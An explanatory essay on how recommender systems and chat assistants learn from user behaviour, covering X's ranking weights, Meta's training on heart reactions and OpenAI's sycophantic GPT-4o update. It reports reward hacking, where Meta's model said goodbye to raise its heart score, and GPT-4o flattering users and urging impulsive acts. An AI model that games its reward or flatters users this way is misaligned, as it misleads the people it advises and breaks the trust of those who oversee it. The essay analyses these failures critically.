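Twitter (now X) released its ranking code in March 2023. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan called this the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. The code didn't include the weights, because the company changed them often and stored them separately. According to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from the New York University research centre CSMaP, the first published weights counted a like as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets and a reply that the author answers as 75. Twitter soon replaced the file of weights, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm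 Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* listed a reply at 13.5.

X published a new version of the system in January 2026, but VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* pointed out that the release omitted the weights. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted". On 13 August, X released most of the working weights and the code that trains the prediction model, as Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) reports. X has continued to adjust the weights. The December figures below come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release with the help of Claude. In the 2023 file, a single weight of −74 covered both "not interested" and muting. Dashes mark weights that the 2023 file or Mick's thread doesn't list.

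| Predicted action | 2023, revised file | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

These weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. People misread them as soon as they came out, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). X added a note the next day explaining how the weights work and saying that a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like. So if a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a typical post, the possible like adds 0.025 to the score and the possible report subtracts less than 0.012.

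A weight therefore reflects how rare an action is as well as how much X values it, so it is hard to infer the company's priorities from the table alone. A common behaviour can have a small weight and still add a lot to the score. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a developer's AI-assisted reading of the August code, found a weight of only 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing, but 25 predicted seconds would add 0.1, as much as a 20% chance of a like. JOPR cautions that the model may rescale its predictions, so the real ratio could be different. In 2023 Narayanan welcomed the apparent absence of viewing time from Twitter's formula, because rewarding it amplifies posts that people can't help staring at.

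As JOPR describes the August code, X adjusts this weighted sum in several ways. It multiplies the score of an author's second post in a feed by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, and the multiplier for later posts never falls below 0.25. It also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75 and spreads out posts that are too similar. Finally, X adds 15 to the reply weight for original posts by people who follow the user back, so a likely reply to one of those posts counts four times as much as usual.

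Authors respond to the weights too. Some write posts designed to extract replies, and Mick found that X had begun labelling these posts. According to the label's description, their predicted replies no longer count towards the score. One switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be active yet.

Narayanan argues that outsiders would need more than a complete table of weights to see what the feed does to people. They would also need the trained models, which companies generally can't release without exposing private data, and experiments on how users and the ranking affect each other over time.

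### Filling gaps in the log

The model has little data about a new user, so it relies on data from people who have behaved similarly. Most systems represent each user and each item as a list of numbers, and training gives similar lists to users who react alike. If people with lists like yours tend to like founder stories, the model predicts a higher probability that you will like one, even if you have never seen one.

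The arithmetic is easiest to see in a simplified form. Suppose our user has seen four founder stories and liked two, while similar users like 10% of them. An estimate of 50% would put too much trust in four observations. A common remedy treats the similar users' rate as if it were some number of extra observations, say 16:

(2 + 0.10 × 16) / (4 + 16) = 18%

After 100 stories and 50 likes, the same formula gives 44%, so the user's own record gradually counts for more. Large neural networks learn a more complicated version of this compromise. It works well for predicting clicks, but people who click on similar things can differ in ways that matter more for advice, such as how much money they have saved.

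Antipov reports that on X a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour, and that the ranking system counts it only if the person saw the post in the home feed. If members of a group chat all open a link to a post and report it, their reports probably won't have the same effect on its ranking as reports from the home feed.

A worse gap in the log, called exposure bias, is that it contains reactions only to what the system showed. JOPR describes X gathering a few thousand candidates for a request and displaying 35, so the user has no chance to react to the rest. A post that the model wrongly scores low gets few impressions, which leaves little data to correct the mistake.

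A post's position in the feed distorts the reactions that do get logged. Suppose 90% of users look at the first post and 30% look at the fifth. The founder's story is first and 9% of users click it, while the sober post is fifth and 6% click it. Dividing each click rate by the share of users who looked gives 10% for the story and 20% for the sober post, so users who saw the sober post were twice as likely to click as users who saw the story. A model trained on the raw click rates would leave the story first, where it would keep getting clicks.

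Engineers can correct for this by giving each click at the fifth position more weight in training, here 1 / 0.30, or about 3.3. To do this, they need to know how many people look at each position, which they can estimate by randomly swapping items for a small share of users. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes another approach at YouTube. A small separate part of the model learns how much of a click is due to position, and the system leaves that part's input blank when it ranks new videos.

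Reweighting can't recover reactions to items nobody saw, so a recommender has to explore by showing some items whose appeal is uncertain. The August code for X could lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place. YouTube's 2016 system also learned from views that began outside its own recommendations, including on other websites, partly so that it could recommend new videos. Exploration gives some users a worse feed today so that the model can learn.

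### How companies choose the weights

A model can learn from the log how likely a reply is, but the log doesn't show how much a reply is worth. People at the company have to decide its value, usually by trial. They pick a new set of weights, run an A/B test and look at measures they care about more, such as retention (whether users are still active after a set period), time spent and revenue. The TikTok document that Smith described gave daily active users as the ultimate goal, with retention and time spent as the measures to optimise. Twitter's engineers reported on the blog of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software (2019), that ranking made people more satisfied, according to usage metrics and surveys, and more likely to come back.

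The system ranks posts using likes and replies as a proxy for retention, and the company picks the weights on those signals using retention as a proxy for value to the user. A company could instead pick the weights using a survey of user welfare, without changing the rest of the system.

Companies often settle for usage partly because detecting small improvements takes a lot of data. Suppose half of users are still active after a month, and a new set of weights would raise this by a tenth of a percentage point. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is 16 × p × (1 − p) / d², where p is the starting rate and d is the change to detect. This gives 16 × 0.25 / 0.001² = 4 million users per group. A large platform can manage this because it records everyone's activity automatically. Getting even a fraction of that number to report how their lives are going would be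 far harder, and the reports would be noisier.

Money can also change the order of posts directly, without requiring evidence that the user would prefer the new order. Narayanan found that Twitter's 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Reach also depended on the competing posts and on how users responded, so a doubled score didn't necessarily double a post's reach. Only Twitter could have measured the actual effect. JOPR found that X's 2026 system can rearrange ordinary posts after ranking them so that advertisements appear next to suitable content.

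Advertising and subscriptions give companies different incentives. Advertisers pay for attention, so each extra session brings in money. A flat monthly fee brings in the same amount however much the subscriber uses the product, but the company pays for the computing power behind every answer from a chat assistant. If subscriptions were its only income, the company would profit most from customers who renew every month but hardly use the product.

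Companies that earn income from both ads and subscriptions face a trade-off, which *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) analyses for AI search tools and chat assistants. In its model, the company decides for each question whether to put an ad in the answer. An ad brings in money now if the user engages with the answer. But repeated ads make users more likely to leave, while good experiences without ads make them more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. The company does best by showing an ad only when the immediate income exceeds the future income it would lose.

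Suppose an ad pays 2 cents and the user has an 80% chance of engaging, so showing it is worth 1.6 cents on average. Leaving it out raises the user's chance of staying from 90% to 92%. If a user who stays is worth a dollar in future income, leaving out the ad is worth 2 cents, and the company should skip it. If a user who stays is worth only 50 cents, leaving out the ad is worth 1 cent, and the company should show it.

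Rival services push the cutoff towards ad-free answers, because annoyed users can switch to a competitor. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, heavy advertising earned more at first but shrank the user base, and switching to ad-free answers later didn't recover what had been lost. These results depend on the assumption that ads drive people away, and no field data support them. The company in the model also maximises only its own income, not the user's welfare.

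### Inferring satisfaction from behaviour

Some researchers have tried to determine how users felt about what they clicked. Companies can survey users and train a ranking model on the answers, but behavioural data is far more plentiful, so there is a strong incentive to learn more from it.

*Interaction-Grounded Learning for Recommender Systems* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022), a workshop paper, presents a method that doesn't fix in advance what a click or a skip means. The method assumes that each user has a hidden reaction to an item, which is satisfied (1), indifferent (0) or dissatisfied (−1), and that the system sees only the feedback this reaction produces. Different users may express the same reaction differently, but the method assumes that each user expresses a given reaction the same way for every item.

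A second model then works backwards, using only the user's feedback to predict which item was shown. Suppose the system picks one of ten images at random, so each has a 10% chance. A skip reveals little about which image it was if this user skips most images, but if the user skips only certain kinds, the model's estimate for the right image might rise to 35%. When the estimate is more than double the original chance, the method treats the user as not indifferent. This assumes that users are indifferent more than half the time. The method also needs one definitely negative signal, such as a dislike button, to tell strong dissatisfaction from strong satisfaction.

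That last requirement mattered a lot in a simulation. A version with only two hidden states, satisfied and not satisfied, alternated between pleasing users and annoying them, because both produce distinctive feedback. The version with three states learned what users wanted even though they expressed 80% of their dissatisfaction by skipping, which is an ambiguous signal.

Maghakian and colleagues also tested both versions on data from a real image recommender with hundreds of millions of users, comparing them with a reward that engineers had designed by hand. The two-state version raised dislikes by an estimated 34%. The three-state version raised clicks by 7%, likes by 3% and dislikes by 7%, but the confidence intervals for all three included no change. It roughly matched the engineers' reward without their manual work. But the experimenters couldn't observe users' satisfaction, so they still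 had to judge the method by clicks, likes and dislikes. The assumption about consistent expression also looks doubtful for advice, because someone may share a joke with friends and read an article about a worrying symptom without responding to it, yet value the article more.

In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (November 2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues use a language model to interpret behaviour in context. They study AI Overviews, the generated summaries that search engines place above their ordinary results. Staying on a page for more than 30 seconds usually counts as a good sign in ordinary search, but it is ambiguous when the page was listed below an AI Overview. A user who searches for how much to save before leaving a job might read a long guide because the overview left out health insurance, or because it answered the question and made them curious about pensions.

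Their system, STaRS, gets the search query, the overview, the user's actions and the text of the pages involved. It interprets each action and marks it as a sign of satisfaction, of dissatisfaction or of neither. Then it predicts the user's rating from 1 to 5. Wang and colleagues train it with the same group-comparison method that the career question illustrated earlier, using this reward:

R = a × (accuracy of the rating) + b × (share of key actions marked correctly)

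Here a and b are weights. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. Accuracy is 1 minus the size of the error divided by 4, so predicting 4 when the user gave 2 gives an accuracy of 0.5. The second term is included because a model can misread every action and still guess the right rating by luck. To decide which marks are correct, Wang and colleagues have a stronger language model analyse each case several times. They keep only the analyses that reach the user's actual rating, take a majority vote on each action, and drop any action whose removal would move the predicted rating by less than one point.

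STaRS was tested on a held-out fifth of 6,589 rated searches from about 5,400 users of a commercial search engine. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with users' ratings, compared with 0.41 for the best conventional model using behaviour and 0.32 for the best automated score of answer quality. Without the reward for marking actions correctly, the correlation fell to 0.41. In a separate test without this training, removing the behaviour data lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35, so the actions carried information that the text lacked.

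The average error was still 1.08 points on a five-point scale, and a correlation of 0.46 means the predictions account for only about a fifth of the variation in ratings. The predictions may be good enough to compare two versions of an overview across many thousands of searches, if the errors are similar for both, but they are much weaker evidence about one answer to one person. Wang and colleagues suggest using predicted satisfaction as a reward for training the overviews, but leave this to future work. That reward would be based on ratings from a pop-up on the results page, which users answered before they could have acted on much of what they read.

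## How chat assistants are trained on users' ratings

Users of chat assistants sometimes rate answers directly, so companies don't have to infer satisfaction from clicks alone. ChatGPT users can press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and Meta AI users can press and hold a message to add a heart. Developers can train a reward model on these ratings, alongside or instead of comparisons made by hired annotators.

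Annotators compare pairs of answers, following guidelines that the company wrote. A live user sees one answer and usually doesn't rate it, and those who do rate it apply whatever standard they like. An annotator might mark down an answer to the career question for leaving out health insurance, because the guidelines mention practical risks. A user might press thumbs-up because the answer got their notice period right, or because it made them feel brave, and the company can't tell which.

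A chat assistant is supposed to help its users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that annotators' priorities often differ from those of ordinary users, and that "the true objective is not to satisfy an annotator". The researchers, who work at Meta, trained versions of the assistant on users' heart reactions and tested them on the public.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

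Han and colleagues wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the link, they looked at how people reacted on their first day with Meta AI and whether they were still active 8 to 14 days later, controlling for several other factors, including how many prompts each person had sent that day. A 10-point rise in the percentage of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down, so they chose hearts.

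The link is modest. If 30% of users normally stay, 8% higher odds would raise that to 31.6%. An increase of ten percentage points is also large when only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, though for someone who receives ten replies on the first day, that is one extra heart. The hearts may not cause anyone to stay, since people who already enjoy chatting with an AI are probably more likely both to add hearts and to come back.

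The team then trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a heart to a response. Each training example contained a response, up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and a label of 1 if the user had added a heart or 0 if not. Only about 0.1% of messages had hearts, so the team raised the share to 10% in the training data. This inflates the model's predictions. Dividing the predicted odds by about 111 corrects for this, so a predicted 50% chance of a heart becomes about 0.9%. The inflation doesn't change how the responses rank, though, and training depends mostly on their ranking.

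A label of 0 is hard to interpret because it covers both wrong answers and correct ones that the user found useful but did not heart. Since 99.9% of messages get no heart, nearly all the good advice Meta AI gives would be labelled 0.

The examples also come from separate conversations, so the model is never given two answers to the same question, and a heart may depend more on the user's mood than on the response. To test how much the lack of pairs matters, the team took a public set of annotators' comparisons and kept only one answer from each pair. The resulting reward model was about 3% less accurate than one trained on the pairs at predicting which answer annotators preferred, and the gap shrank with more data. Because the labels still came from annotators, the test didn't measure how much accuracy is lost when hearts replace careful judgements.

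The finished model, called P[Love], predicts hearts well. Given one message with a heart and one without, it scores the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. The team also used it to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta had tested those versions on live users. The team recommends using the score, along with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, to help decide which versions to release.

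P[Love] was much worse at distinguishing factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues read the messages that had received hearts and found encouragement, warm goodbyes, and factual answers that users *perceived* as correct. Hearts therefore don't indicate whether an answer is true when users can't tell it from a convincing false one. The model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people rarely react well to refusals. Filtering the training data barely helped. The researchers concluded that P[Love] was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

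### What training on hearts changed

They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. For each prompt, the model wrote four candidate responses, and training moved it towards the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The score combined three reward models. Those for helpfulness and safety were based on annotators' judgements, and the third was P[Love]. The versions differed only in the weight given to P[Love].

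| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Weight on safety | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts. The baseline got about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The aggressive version's 28% gain is reliable, but the moderate version's 9.7% gain has a 95% confidence interval from 0.7% to 18.7%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent. Meta randomly assigned users rather than individual prompts to each version, and one enthusiastic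 user can give many hearts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so these percentages are hard to interpret, and the differences between scores are more informative. If the scores follow the standard formula, the aggressive version's drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline response to a typical aggressive one about 56% of the time. For the moderate version, which dropped by 0.07, the figure is about 52%. The aggressive version was noticeably less helpful by annotators' standards, though far from useless. The paper's introduction says that training maintained helpfulness and safety, but both fell somewhat.

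The most visible change was in tone. Responses became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

The model also started saying goodbye too often. People tend to add a heart as they finish a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. Training on hearts therefore rewarded farewells, even when they made no sense. The aggressive version said goodbye when a user typed gibberish, and again when the user typed more. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing better at what the score was meant to measure.

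Most of the extra hearts must have come from something other than the goodbyes, probably the warmer tone. The aggressive version used "bye" in about 20,800 more messages per million than the baseline. If each had twice the usual 0.1% chance of a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts. Removing the goodbyes would have fixed an embarrassing bug but left in place most of the effect of training on hearts, which nobody could have found by counting a word.

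Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many responses with a question. Some of the lost questions were fillers like "How can I help you further?", but the count would also include useful ones, such as asking someone who is thinking of leaving a job, "How many months of savings do you have?" A question like that rarely earns a heart, even if it leads to much better advice two messages later.

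Part of the problem may be how Meta combined the rewards. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't score the responses that were being scored for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. A goodbye would then still earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when they had just said hello. This could prevent the more absurd failures, but it relies on annotators to recognise bad advice, and Meta used hearts because annotators' judgement wasn't enough.

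### Why predicting hearts says nothing about welfare

The high correlation of 0.95 is between predicted and actual hearts. Suppose that "resign and trust your instincts" gets three hearts per thousand users and "wait until you have paying customers" gets one. A perfect predictor of hearts would rank the first answer higher even if everyone who resigned went bankrupt, because the data include nothing that happens after the conversation.

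Meta's case for hearts therefore rests on their link to retention, and retention is another behaviour. One might hope that if hearts go with retention and retention goes with welfare, then hearts must go with welfare. But correlations don't combine like that. If the first two correlations are a and b, the third can lie anywhere between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

If the correlation between hearts and retention and the correlation between retention and welfare are both 0.5, the correlation between hearts and welfare can be anything from −0.5 to 1. The users who gave the most hearts could therefore be doing worse than average, even though hearts are moderately good evidence of retention and retention is moderately good evidence of welfare. The link Meta found between hearts and retention appears to be much weaker than 0.5. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical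 proxy rather than a true measure of satisfaction.

The 0.95 is also limited because Meta hadn't trained any of the ten earlier versions to get hearts, so the test showed how well P[Love] worked before anyone optimised against it. P[Love] still predicted the right direction afterwards, as its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one, and live hearts rose too. But proxies often become less reliable under stronger optimisation.

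### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's trouble with user ratings was more public. Since May 2024, OpenAI had released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. For each update, engineers tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. The April 2025 update included fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users.

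Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company didn't give the weights, but a made-up example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8.

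| Weight on primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

Adding the thumbs signal or weakening the primary signal leaves the frank answer ahead if only one change is made, but making both puts the flattering answer ahead. An engineer who tested each change separately would not have seen the problem.

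*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI then narrowed the candidates to a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran A/B tests on them. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it every day.

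Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off, being too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with praise. Accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI acted on the favourable results from users despite the testers' unease.

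The update reached everyone by Friday 25 April, and complaints began right away. When someone asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI later said that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act impulsively. This behaviour went against the company's published rules for its models. As Fortune pointed out at the time, those rules state that the assistant is there to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time".

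On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about a day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that examined HH found that its training had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

The A/B test's failure to catch this isn't surprising, because the test relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new reward had trained the model to earn a thumbs-up. A flattering model would do well on such a test whether or not its advice had improved. The Model Behavior team was applying a different standard, but it had no numbers to support its view because OpenAI's pre-launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

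Users liked HH in the test but complained about it a few days later, perhaps because the most vocal users had different tastes from the average. Flattery is probably also easier to enjoy in your own conversation than in somebody else's, and an A/B test records only users' reactions to their own conversations. A person may be pleased to hear that their business idea "has potential", but trust that praise less after seeing it given to an idea involving soggy cereal.

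Training on hearts made Meta AI end conversations too early, whereas HH did too much to prolong them. People often give hearts as they leave, while OpenAI had picked HH partly because users returned to it. The effect of training on user feedback is therefore hard to predict without knowing which reaction is counted and when people give it.

The late-March version that OpenAI restored in the rollback was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which included that version. The company kept it because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than earlier ones. If the thumbs reward first appeared in April, as OpenAI's account suggests, it can't have caused the sycophancy in March.

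### What OpenAI has said and done since

OpenAI's first explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account on 2 May promised several changes:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good.
- Pre-launch checks will include tests for sycophancy.
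- Hands-on testing will count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates will go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI will announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The company also admitted that personal advice hadn't been a primary focus, and that far more people were using ChatGPT for it than a year before.

These promises are mainly about catching a bad model before release, and they don't include ending the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback", but it didn't explain what had changed. It also said it was working on ways to measure usefulness over the long term, rather than whether users liked an answer in the moment.

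OpenAI released GPT-5 the same month and reported significant progress in minimising sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the new model as less validating and more willing to push back against delusions. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. The technology newsletter Platformer reported that making the model less sycophantic had reduced engagement.

The pressure to reverse this came quickly. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a December memo in which Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According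 to the article, this meant relying more on data that includes one-click feedback from users, rather than on professionals' evaluations. Altman believed that the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach. Someone who had worked on GPT-4o called the rise in daily users that this approach produced a "'wow' bump".

According to a passage the blogger ziyunli quotes in notes with the same title as the *Journal* article, ChatGPT showed users pairs of responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning. Meta found much the same with hearts, which changed how its assistant talked far more than how often it was right.

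OpenAI has also responded to users in ways that don't involve a reward signal. It told Fortune (2026) that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it had considered feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, and it let users choose among several styles and tones. Choosing a friendly tone is a less ambiguous request for friendliness than giving a thumbs-up to a warm and flattering answer, since the user may have liked the warmth or the flattery. Whether a model can be made warmer without also becoming more agreeable is a separate question.

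Companies have taken different approaches. Han and colleagues want Meta to try signals such as retention and trust, and to add stricter limits on reward hacking. Anthropic had copies of Claude grade relationship advice against written principles.

### The case for user feedback

Despite what happened with the GPT-4o update, users' ratings can still be worth training on, because users know things that annotators don't. If ChatGPT suggests a fix for a broken spreadsheet, the user can test it, while an annotator might only be able to judge whether it looks plausible. The user also knows whether the advice fits their budget, their family and what they have already tried.

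Annotators have biases too. They follow a company's guidelines, so a model trained only on their choices reflects what that company thinks people should want. If most users find the resulting answers preachy or too long, the company should probably take their opinion into account.

A thumbs-down is especially informative. OpenAI says it "usually means something went wrong". That seems right, because few people bother to complain about an answer that helped them. But a model can still learn the wrong thing from a signal that is right most of the time.

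Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 1,000 answers about careers. Of these, 700 contain a fault, such as a wrong tax threshold, an outdated visa rule or a misread question. The other 300 are sound, but users didn't want to hear them. The 700 faults have little in common, and a reward model that can't check facts will have difficulty learning to detect them. The 300 sound answers all disagreed with the user, which is easy to detect from the text. The reward model may therefore learn to penalize disagreement more reliably than faults, even though faults caused most of the low ratings.

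A person reading the same 1,000 conversations could correct the tax threshold and leave the unwelcome advice unchanged. This takes much more work than adding a term to the reward, but language models could do some of the sorting if they can check the facts. Similarly, the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw HH came from users, as ratings do, but in words that its staff could read and assess.

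## Why pooled behaviour can misreport what users want

Some faults in a reward are in the data before any system trains on it, and collecting more of the same data doesn't fix them. People act against their own wishes, and a single score for millions of people hides how much an answer matters to each of them.

### Conflict within one person

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people whose choices don't match their preferences. It introduces the model with a party guest who absent-mindedly eats a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes that somebody will move it out of reach. The platform in the model can observe only how much its users consume. Its only goal is to make them happy, so greed can't explain anything that goes wrong.

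The paper models each user as having an impulsive side (system 1) and a reflective side (system 2). The user watches videos one at a time. If a video appeals to the impulsive side, the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app at all, and it correctly anticipates how the impulsive side will behave.

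The model needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of a video while the reflective side still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in that time.
- q is the chance, after each video, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that a video appeals to the impulsive side, which the paper calls moreishness.

On average, the reflective side wants 1 / (1 − q) videos. The impulsive side then adds another p / (1 − p), which are worth nothing to the user and cost W each. This gives:

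Expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Expected utility = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.8. The user wants five videos and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Videos watched | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
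| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The longest possible session is 15 videos, which occurs when p is about 0.91, and it leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. A platform that maximises session length will therefore keep making its videos more moreish until the app is worth nothing to the user. If it goes slightly further, the user quits. The platform's data would show engagement rising steadily and then dropping to zero without warning.

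The platform also can't tell from a session's length why it was long. If q rises to 0.9 and p is zero, the user watches ten videos and gains 20. If q stays at 0.8 and p is 0.83, the user also watches ten videos but gains only 5.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because what makes a video hard to stop watching can also make it better. Suppose v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1. The user is best off when p is about 0.55, with a utility of 11.5 instead of 10. But session length keeps growing until p is about 0.94, where utility is again zero.

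Engagement can mislead even when the user never acts on impulse. If watching a video takes time worth 1 to the user, ten videos worth 1.5 each give a net utility of 5, while five videos worth 3 each give 10. Kleinberg and colleagues mention a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chat assistant that takes ten messages to answer a question it could have answered in two has the same fault.

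The model leaves out some things that probably matter. It assumes that users know how their visits tend to turn out, and that watching videos today doesn't change what they want tomorrow. It also assumes that the reflective side's preferences are the real ones. But it explains how people can spend hours on something they would hardly miss. The paper cites experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier.

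### Steering the algorithm by hand

A user who knows that the algorithm learns from behaviour could try to train it by refusing to click on tempting recommendations. Shirali works out how much foresight this takes. In this version of the model, the user's reflective side decides whether to play a recommendation, and the impulsive side decides how long to keep listening.

Suppose a worker wants calm music but also loves a certain singer, and listens for 20 minutes when offered the singer's songs but only 10 when offered calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening time will keep recommending the singer unless the worker refuses the singer's songs more than half the time. Each refusal means giving up music the worker would have enjoyed, in return for better recommendations later.

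This is worth doing only if the worker looks more than b / (b − a) recommendations ahead, where b is the value of calm music to the worker and a is the value of the singer. With values of 10 and 8, that is five recommendations. With values of 10 and 9.5, it is 20, because a smaller improvement takes longer to make up for the initial loss. The threshold applies when enough other listeners really prefer the singer that the algorithm initially expects everyone to. A less patient worker plays the singer every time, and their data look the same as a devoted fan's.

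A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a slight nuisance. If each press lowers the worker's utility by 0.5, the threshold falls from 5 recommendations to 3.25. The worker can press the button and still play the singer some of the time, so sending the message means giving up less music.

Shirali applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot that keeps people talking by validating their feelings, even if this delays their progress. The user may have thought carefully about whether to open the chatbot, but much less carefully about when to stop.

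*Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) found that users deliberately use behaviour such as clicks to make recommendations more varied or more relevant, which the paper calls intentional implicit feedback. Unintentional feedback was most common when users were consuming content or looking for something specific. A log therefore mixes clicks that users meant as instructions with clicks they didn't, and usually doesn't record which is which.

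Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that pooled behavioural data favours impulses because quick emotional reactions are more frequent and more consistent across people than considered judgements, and so are easier to predict. An evening on a feed can produce hundreds of quick reactions and perhaps one considered judgement about whether the evening was well spent. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore mostly learn the reactions. Lerman calls this mismatch between predicting behaviour and serving people's goals "functional misalignment", because the system is working as designed.

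According to Lerman, two other mechanisms make the mismatch worse. Recommendations change behaviour, which then becomes training data, and across millions of people these loops can produce effects that nobody intended. In the MusicLab experiment, for example, participants rated unknown songs that the site ranked by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to get early downloads moved up the list and got more. The same song could do well in one group and badly in another under identical conditions, and its quality, measured separately, was a poor guide to its popularity. So the download counts partly reflected what earlier visitors had happened to download.

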